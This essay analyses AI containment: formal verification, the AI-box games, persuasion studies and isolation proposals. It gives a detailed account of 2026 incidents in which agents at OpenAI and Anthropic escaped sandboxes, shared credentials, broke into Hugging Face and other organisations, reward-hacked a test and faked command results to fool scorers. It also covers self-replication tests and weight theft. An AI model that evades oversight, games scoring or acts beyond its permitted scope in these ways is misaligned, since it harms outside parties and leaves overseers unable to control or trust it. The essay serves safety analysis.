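If a system answers only "yes", without reasons, people must either trust it or do the work themselves. Code can be read in full, but readers can still miss what matters. In early 2024, someone hid a back door in xz, an open-source compression tool found in most versions of Linux, after spending more than two years winning the project's trust. Anyone could have inspected the files, but the back door was discovered because Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his machine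 were taking about half a second too long.

Original work is usually harder to check. An engineer reviewing a completely new type of bridge has fewer comparisons than she would for an ordinary one, and may not know which failures to look for. Scientific explanations have the same problem. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift, but most geologists did not accept it until the 1960s. Their doubt was reasonable, because he had no convincing account of what could move a continent. A laboratory with a similarly original answer from an untrusted AI could wait decades for confirmation, or act without being sure the answer was right.

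Formal mathematics is the main exception, because software can check a formal proof just as reliably when its ideas are unfamiliar. Human reviewers can struggle to do the same. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It ran to more than 500 pages and used a framework he had invented. When a journal published it in 2021, many specialists still rejected it. Thomas Hales had less trouble with his 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, but after years of work the referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the proof in a formal language, and by 2014 software had checked every step.

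Operators could delete the proof and keep only the checker's verdict. The AI could then withhold a proof, but it could not get a false statement approved unless the checker had a flaw, so the checker's approval is far more trustworthy than an oracle's "yes". *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) recommends building robust oracles for narrow fields like mathematics, partly because a larger AI might exploit flaws in those oracles to manipulate its user.

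But few of the things people want from AI are theorems. The OpenAI mathematics manuscripts that come with Lean proofs are much easier to accept from an untrusted system than drug designs would be, because nobody can write "this drug is safe for people" as a formal statement that software can check.

### The AI-box role-plays

People have to check whatever software can't, and a clever enough system might persuade them to let it out. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to show this with a role-play. He played a boxed AI, another person played the gatekeeper, and they exchanged text messages for at least two hours. He reported on his own page that the first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, both let him out, although he would have owed them $10 and $20 respectively for keeping him in. The players had agreed in advance on only two rules, the minimum time and secrecy, and nobody has published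 the conversations.

Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol for future games, which *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarizes. The AI player may not use real bribes or threats, the gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full two hours, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses it. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes Yudkowsky on three later games with stakes of up to $5,000. He won one, lost the next two and stopped playing.

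Three wins in five games is very little evidence. Even if the games were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. They weren't, because the gatekeepers were volunteers curious about the game, and one unusual person played the AI every time. Without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument that would work on a real operator or to one that made sense only within a game. Other people have played with mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, and changed the rules along the way.

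The rules also remove a real operator's best defences. A reader of *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game that the AI player lost, commented that the sensible response to a real AI would be to think about its offer overnight and consult other smart people. The game does not allow that. On the other hand, the AI player was only human. If we believe the reports, the games show that some gatekeepers would open the box, but not how often a trained one would.

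### Controlled experiments on persuasion

Much better evidence now exists about whether AI is more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 participants took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted ratings compared with the control group, and how much larger the AI's shift was.

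| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

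In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6p compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its writing. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Operators could impose a similar limit on a contained system with little downside. The limit would protect less well against a system that persuaded in some other way, since the experiment tested only models that rely on presenting many facts.

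These results don't transfer directly to trained staff. The participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI, and they had no duty to resist it. Shifting someone's view on a policy question by 13 points is also very different from persuading them to break a safety rule. But telling people they are talking to an AI may not help much, as Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The coaching was for persuaders, so nobody has yet tested whether training helps people resist persuasion. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. Staff who work with a system every day would not get months away from it, and whether the effects of repeated conversations add up is unknown.

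The most important finding for staff is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Experts would surely do better in their own field, but an original answer may take them outside it.

Requiring several people to agree helps if they judge independently. *Guillotine*, for example, requires five of its seven administrators to agree before the isolation can be relaxed. If each had an independent 10% chance of giving in, the chance of at least five doing so would be about 1 in 5,700. If they all read the same argument, and what convinces one tends to convince the rest, the chance could be close to 10%. It would therefore be safer if some of them never talked to the system.

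### Systems taught nothing about people

Some researchers think isolation could be fairly easy if the system never learned about people. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a proposal called "STEM AI". Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it was not thinking about anything else. A system with no information about people can hardly plan to manipulate them. Go programs are already trained without learning about people, and practice at Go has not made any of them better at persuasion. Supporters add that engineers could keep stray information out by removing clocks, network access and randomness from the sandbox, with little or no loss of speed.

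Chalmers also thought that a leakproof world would have to keep information from getting in, which he saw would be difficult because people design that world and its quirks are evidence about them. Scientific problems also contain clues about the people who set them. For example, a set of exercises about chip layout reveals what its authors can manufacture and roughly what they want computers for. A system that examined its own workings might also guess that somebody had built it.

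The stronger reply is that isolation makes a system less useful. A system can prove theorems without knowing anything about the world, but to cure a cancer it needs a lot of physics, chemistry and mammalian biology. To design a better chip, it has to know how present factories work, which tools are on the market and what customers want the chip to do. Somebody would probably have to explain much of this in English. So the claim that isolation doesn't reduce performance can be true only of the tasks the system can still do. Today's leading models also learn mostly from human writing, so developers would have to give up much of what has worked best so far. A competitor could also build an unrestricted system, and a system confined to mathematics would be little help against it.

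A system that knows nothing about people can still produce harmful output. In 2022 a small American drug company reported an experiment with its molecule-design program, which normally avoids toxicity. When researchers set it to favor toxicity instead, it generated 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. The program needed no knowledge of persuasion, because people had chosen the goal and could read the results. The proposal is most convincing for formal mathematics, where the system needs no facts about people and software can check its output.

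### The pressure to connect systems

All these restrictions make a system slower or narrower, and customers mostly pay for speed and breadth. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, and political campaigns reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. The donation experiment helps explain the appeal. A fundraiser who could triple what each conversation brings in would have a strong reason to connect an AI to the public, and rivals would have a reason to copy her.

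The incentive may be even stronger inside the laboratories. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August, according to the company's own ratings. To lead such work, a model needs to read the company's code, run programs and start experiments on expensive chips, which it couldn't do if it were limited to yes-or-no answers. If Anthropic removed that access, it would lose much of the speed-up that METR measured, while its competitors kept theirs.

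Vinge predicted in 1993 that competition would favour developers who left out the strictest rules. Chalmers imagined people studying an AI in isolation before deciding whether to connect it. But developers now give agents tools during training, because the agents have to learn to use them.

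## What happened when AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026

An agent that is learning to write and run programs often has to install other people's software first. At OpenAI, agents in sandboxes without internet access could get this software from an internal server that downloaded packages from the internet for them. Between May and July 2026, agents used this server first to communicate with each other and then to get out of their sandboxes.

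### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report it published the same day in August. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. In Lampson's terms, the server had become a storage channel. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity around then, but the people who later led the security response did not know that agents were using the server as a message board.

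On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that agents were exchanging messages through the server, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic then grew until the server crashed on 4 July. Over the next two days, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and switched to a rebuilt server, which erased the messages. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July. The first runs that outside investigators later examined had begun about three hours earlier.

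These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a specified flaw in a program into a working break-in. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of secret data called a flag. OpenAI turned off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full hacking ability. On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks found new ways to leave messages. One message board soon became much busier than the others, with 53 agents posting 1,188 messages in its first three hours.

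On 10 July, an agent found 14 working logins in a public dataset. They were for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agent shared them with the others, and the next day agents used them and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process users' datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and took a limited amount of other private data.

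Most of the attack was over by the time Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators could not find out why, but they think an outside process ended the runs. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so the agents probably stopped by luck.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, another alarm at OpenAI led staff to agents that had taken administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had picked up keys that earlier agents had left on the server. A complete reset between tests is supposed to remove such keys. On 20 July, staff matched stolen credentials with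 ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

### Why the agents did it

The main outside check on this account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

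ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which would be about 270 tasks or more. Since that is more than 198, models may have produced correct answers to some of the impossible tasks without using the specified flaw.

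#### Cheating and persistence

An agent with an impossible task could still hope to pass by reward hacking. METR reports that within hours of finding one another, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have just submitted the flag. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how that check worked.

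OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR's team used software to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, and most of the 100 gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
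| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly looking for the scoring program, and about 30 for solutions or records of other attempts. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail, and an agent looking for records of other attempts may have been trying to find clues about the scoring.

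OpenAI traced the cheating to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. The agent found a way to copy the original and received a high reward for submitting the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed the systems around them more and more often. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent. Agents rarely gave up on a task, and those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

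#### Messages and borrowed goals

OpenAI teaches its models to divide work with other agents, using a tool made for that purpose. It believes the research model generalised from this and learned to improvise communication channels when the tool was missing. According to OpenAI's technical report, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during the training run, but serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply.

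On the message board, agents also took on one another's goals. One agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after noting that its instructions did not cover real outside systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents acted as coordinators and handed out work. When agents were near the end of their budgets, others recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' scores but give the rest useful information.

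Some agents declined to take part in the attack, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it.

#### Missing safeguards

OpenAI already had software that reads chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The late-May observations and the alarm on 27 June were further chances to stop the agents without any new technology.

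In preliminary experiments, the company also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, about seven would have been left, though it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face logins and share them with the other agents.

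#### How reliable the findings are

The basic facts of the break-in do not depend on OpenAI's word, because Hugging Face reported it first and the investigators examined the agents' messages themselves. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert interviewed for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, described OpenAI's first disclosure as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company that sells AI may gain from announcing that its models can break into another firm.

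The outside investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how good OpenAI's safeguards were. METR says it chose some of the wording partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* thought the terms far too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes.

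The transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they read about. The investigators did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents were trying to do.

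### Other cases in 2026

Anthropic's models got out in a simpler way, because their internet access had been left on by mistake during hacking tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September, according to Hindustan Times. The first three affected three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered another party's system and read a user's personal information after trying and failing to abort.

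The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs (about 8%). Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These totals don't show which model is more prone to unsanctioned actions, because they also depend on how many runs each model had. According to Hindustan Times, the models tended to use social engineering, deceiving people to get information or access.

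Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mentions a milder case at Google, whose Gemini model attacked some websites. His *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections. A prompt injection is text with hidden instructions for any AI that reads it, and a self-replicating one gets the AI to spread the text. Green notes that nobody had yet seen the self-replicating kind outside a laboratory.

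OpenAI had another escape after announcing stricter controls. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press reported that agents had also probed US government websites during the summer. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent whose working memory had been reset wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so it did not escape. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections.

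Counts of such incidents vary widely. METR has documented 44 involving the agents of major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Its list includes faked results and actions that users did not want, as well as escapes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total, so the two organisations must be counting different things. The Centre's daily rate was a record, up from the previous peak of 10.5 in March, but it covers only reported incidents, and news of the Hugging Face attack may have prompted more reports.

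### Security failure or training failure

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief about the OpenAI case on 21 September. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions for losing control of an AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. People who call the escapes ordinary security failures are talking mainly about the environment, while those who blame training mainly mean the goal.

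#### The case for ordinary security failures

The panel treats neglect of basic security as the "default interpretation" of the incident, and the record supports this. Many sandboxes shared one login for an internet-connected server. The monitoring that would have raised the alarm was off, and staff who saw warning signs either did not pass them on or let the test continue. Green adds that when OpenAI rebuilt the server in July, it did not fix an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Agents used a published flaw of this kind on 19 July to extend their control over OpenAI's machines. Any competent security reviewer could have objected to most of these failures without knowing anything about AI.

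Fixing published flaws would not have been enough, because the agents also found several that nobody had known about. After the rebuild, they soon found a new way out. The better engineering answer is to give agents access to fewer things. A sandbox with no shared server would have been safe from that server's flaws, known or unknown. OpenAI has since removed the server from its research sandboxes and put high-risk code behind two separate layers of network controls. It says that agents working together do not change the rules of computer security, but they make the consequences of mistakes much worse.

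The September escape counts against this view but doesn't refute it. OpenAI may simply not have finished the work. But it still left a route open just after a very public failure, when it had every reason to be careful.

#### The case against the training

The panel considers a second possibility much more serious. It is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals that nobody assigned, and can make them break safety rules they understand and then hide it. The evidence is stronger for some of these three claims than for others.

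There is good evidence that agents knowingly broke instructions. ExploitGym's instructions limited each agent to the specified flaw, and METR found chains of thought in which the agent correctly stated this limit before exceeding it. One agent noted that the user "only authorizes target server". The investigators found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, although they ran this check on only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time. A chain of thought may not fully reflect how a model reached its decision, but an agent that wrote down a rule before breaking it almost certainly knew the rule.

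Some agents also tried to conceal what they were doing. In the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and, as far as anyone could tell, not people. At least 20% of the agents in the data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which an agent faked the result of a command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the final logs that its graders and monitors receive, but METR's team found faked results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The fakes were obvious and the steps that set them up were visible, but anyone relying on those transcripts would still have had to notice them.

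The claim that agents adopted goals of their own is the weakest of the three. Most were trying to get a passing score, which OpenAI had rewarded them for. A minority stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected access and information for the group, which some of them called a "swarm". Nobody had given them this goal, but they probably adopted it because helping the group had seemed a good way to pass the test.

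Stuart Russell gave a different explanation, closer to Wiener's bottle factory example. At the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November, he said the attack happened because OpenAI had asked the agents "to do well on a cyber exam", and stealing from another company was a way to do well. On this account, the goal in the test was dangerous enough without proper limits, so the agents did not need a faulty goal from training. Russell also said that agents had taken over a big part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The technical report describes administrator control of a research cluster and access to some cloud credentials, which is bad but may be less than his audience imagined.

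#### How the two fit together

Both explanations can be true, because one is about why the agents were able to get out and the other is about why they tried. Either a better sandbox or agents that stopped and reported an impossible task would have prevented the harm. Anthropic's incidents fit the security explanation better than OpenAI's do, since Anthropic's models did not have to break through anything to reach the internet. Even so, a more careful model might have detected that it was deleting a real company's records.

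The security explanation for what went wrong in July has stronger evidence, because the lapses are documented and most have an obvious remedy. The training explanation depends largely on OpenAI's later analysis of its own training runs. Cheating became more common during training, but nobody has published a comparison with a similar model trained without the faulty tasks. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". The product instructions also had a large effect, which suggests that the agents' conduct depended a lot on their circumstances and was not a fixed result of training.

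Good engineering may not keep preventing escapes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is concerned that safeguards designed today may not work once agents can understand and plan around them. The cases of 2026 can't settle whether that is right, because the safeguards were poor and the agents only partly understood them. In its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel therefore gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and notes only that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

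### What the escapes imply for a more innovative system

The agents at OpenAI met part of the definition of a truly innovative AI, because they came up with and used ideas in computer security that their makers had not foreseen. The claim that such a system could find unforeseen means to its goals rested mostly on argument before 2026, but now has a well-documented example. That example is also strong evidence against any container that works by blocking known routes, since OpenAI tried that on 5 and 6 July and it failed almost at once.

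The agents were much worse at judging their ideas. They spent days on work that relied on a wrong guess about the scoring program. They repeatedly predicted when their machines would reset, and at least two of their confident predictions were wrong. They also got in one another's way, and some ignored other agents' requests to pause. A system with better judgement might have submitted the flag on the first night and attacked nobody. OpenAI would then have had a false test result and might not have known that anything was wrong.

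This matters because OpenAI noticed the agents largely because they were clumsy. In early July, they crashed the server they depended on by sending it too much traffic, and on 19 July their unusual requests set off an alarm. A more capable system with the same aims could be harder to detect. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one we get. That is speculative, because monitoring may improve as fast as the agents do, but developers should not assume that the next group of agents will be as easy to notice.

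The agents were after test scores rather than power, which is somewhat reassuring. Christiano also noted this difference from a takeover attempt. Still, two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, so many of them were collecting resources as a means to a modest goal. This is better evidence for instrumental convergence than any thought experiment about a chess robot. There was less support for the other half of that idea, that agents will avoid being shut down. Several agents agreed to experiments that would end their own runs or make their tasks impossible because the results would help the others, so if they were protecting anything, it was the group's chance of success.

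All of the test environments were much weaker than the best that people could build. Many of OpenAI's agents could write to a shared server, and they had nothing like the layers of *Guillotine* around them. The escapes of 2026 therefore show what happens when inventive agents are held by ordinary precautions, but provide little evidence about whether a much stronger container would hold them. They do suggest how quickly agents can find a weak point, so a developer that plans to fix the gaps in a container as they appear may have only a few hours to do so.

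## Copies, shutdown and other developers

Even a perfect container holds only the copies inside it. Someone may steal the model's weights, the developer may publish them, or another laboratory may build a similar system and guard it less well. Any of these can put the system, or one like it, on machines that the original developer cannot switch off.

### Shutting down a system in a known place

To shut down a system that runs in one known place, someone has to know of a reason to do it, have the authority, and be able to reach a switch the system does not control. Cutting the power to the building stops the system, provided the backup generators don't start. The operators then have to secure the weights and check that the system left nothing running elsewhere.

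Companies already run many copies of their commercial models, often in several data centres. A company can stop every copy with a single decision because it owns or rents the machines, but it might hesitate if it doubted the alarm, since stopping them all would cut off every customer. A process at OpenAI probably ended many of the runs behind the attack on Hugging Face, but it could not have stopped a copy of the model running on Hugging Face's own machines.

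### Shutting down copies on other people's machines

To shut down a system that has spread to other people's computers, somebody has to find every copy and get each computer's owner to remove it before the remaining copies can replace the lost ones. The owners are often subject to different countries' laws. If there are 1,000 copies and investigators have an independent 99% chance of finding each one, they will miss ten on average, and their chance of finding them all is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000.

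Governments may also lose time working out who or what is attacking them. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need, because the international response depended on it.

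The largest models are easier to find because of their size. Chips with 80 gigabytes of memory are common in data centres, and a model with one terabyte of weights would need 13 of them just to hold the weights. Few home computers could run such a model, and the owner of a suitable server may notice that it is busy. But engineers can shrink the model by storing each weight less precisely, with some loss of quality. At a quarter of its original size, it would fit on four chips.

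#### Tests of self-replication

A system could also spread without human help if it had the four abilities identified in *RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025. It would have to obtain its own weights, get money or computing power, set up a working copy on a new machine, and keep that copy running without people regaining control. The institute tested parts of each ability separately in sandboxes, mostly with simulated versions of outside services.

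The best of seven models tested in 2025 had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, and on nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions. This is a fairly low standard, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts would meet it. All the models failed the identity check that a bank might use, and they had trouble setting up copies that lasted.

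Later results from the UK AI Security Institute cover 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Those two models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up and maintaining copies. A real attempt would need every stage to work without anyone noticing. If each of the four stages had an independent 60% chance of succeeding, all four would succeed only about 13% of the time.

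A model that fails at a necessary part of self-replication probably can't replicate itself, but the UK AI Security Institute says that even a perfect score on the tests would not show that a model could do so in the real world, or that it would try without being told to. The institute had seen no spontaneous attempts. These results are more than a year old, and the models that escaped in 2026 were much better at computer security than those tested.

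*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) distinguishes agents that replicate on their own initiative from those that people release deliberately. It warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release a self-replicating agent. Evidence that models don't replicate spontaneously does not reduce the risk from deliberate release.

#### Drastic options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States could carry out alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, finds none of them reliable.

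The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the electricity grid did not. People would lose the power and communications they needed to fight the AI, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

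Shutting down the internet would disrupt banks, emergency services and much else, though it would not involve nuclear weapons. It would also be very hard, because the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not all of it. The United States has more influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run most of its central servers, but an AI could bypass that system by using the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only slow the AI's spread, and people would then have to remove the existing copies without using the internet to coordinate.

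Vermeer thinks other AI tools are relatively more likely to help. One type would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed, and another would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The second type could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take computing power wherever it could find it. But this second type might need as much independence as the rogue AI to succeed, and then people could lose control of it too.

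Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would be better whenever people know where the targets are, so his findings don't rule out every response. He finds that shutdown would do far more harm once copies have spread, and concludes that prevention and international planning before a crisis matter most.

### Theft of weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels based on which attackers a developer could probably keep out.

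| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal groups and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*Securing AI Model Weights* covers 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary by Irregular, the security company of one of its co-authors. Besides hacking, a developer has to worry about bribed employees, tampered equipment and people who walk into the building.

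No laboratory publishes its level, according to *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI. There is some indirect evidence. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its stated aim was to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, which would put it near level 3. The agents that took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster in July had the advantage of starting inside the company, but level 5 has to protect against such attackers too.

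The highest security level, SL5, is still only planned. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for developers to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to arrange. Metaculus forecasters expect "weakly general AI" in August 2028, so a developer that started now might still finish too late. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the level sooner. He also warns that AI will make less-resourced attackers more dangerous, so a laboratory could become less secure even if its defences stayed the same.

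### Release and independent development

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to shut it down. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, announced Ergo, an open model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up just over a terabyte, and customers may download, modify and run them on their own machines. The UK AI Security Institute points out that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a published model, and that its developer can't fix faults in copies it doesn't host. Publishing weights also has benefits, because outsiders can study the model and no single company decides how everyone may use it.

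Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute cites a lag of four months on a general index of benchmark scores and up to eight on METR's longer tasks, perhaps because developers of open models concentrate on popular benchmarks. An open model can therefore match a closed one's score while remaining worse at long, independent work. But on any of these estimates, a laboratory that perfectly contained the first truly innovative AI might have less than a year before anyone with enough chips could run a similar system. The lag may grow or shrink, since it depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best models.

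Other developers don't need stolen weights if they can learn how the original model worked. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that some techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Such techniques are also spread across code, documents and people's memories, so a developer can't lock them in one place as it can a file of weights. Sometimes competitors only need to know that something is possible. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without publishing the method. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model with similar scores in mathematics and programming.

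### The risk from ten developers

Suppose that ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of a serious escape, meaning one that nobody can reverse, and that their failures are independent. If *n* is the number of developers, *p* the yearly chance for each and *T* the number of years, the chance of at least one serious escape is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{nT} = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The 1% is an assumption, and there are no data to estimate it from. The calculation is useful for seeing what different changes would achieve.

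| Assumption | Chance of at least one serious escape in ten years |
|---|---|
| Ten developers at 1% a year | 63% |
| The same, but one of them never fails | 60% |
| Three developers at 1% | 26% |
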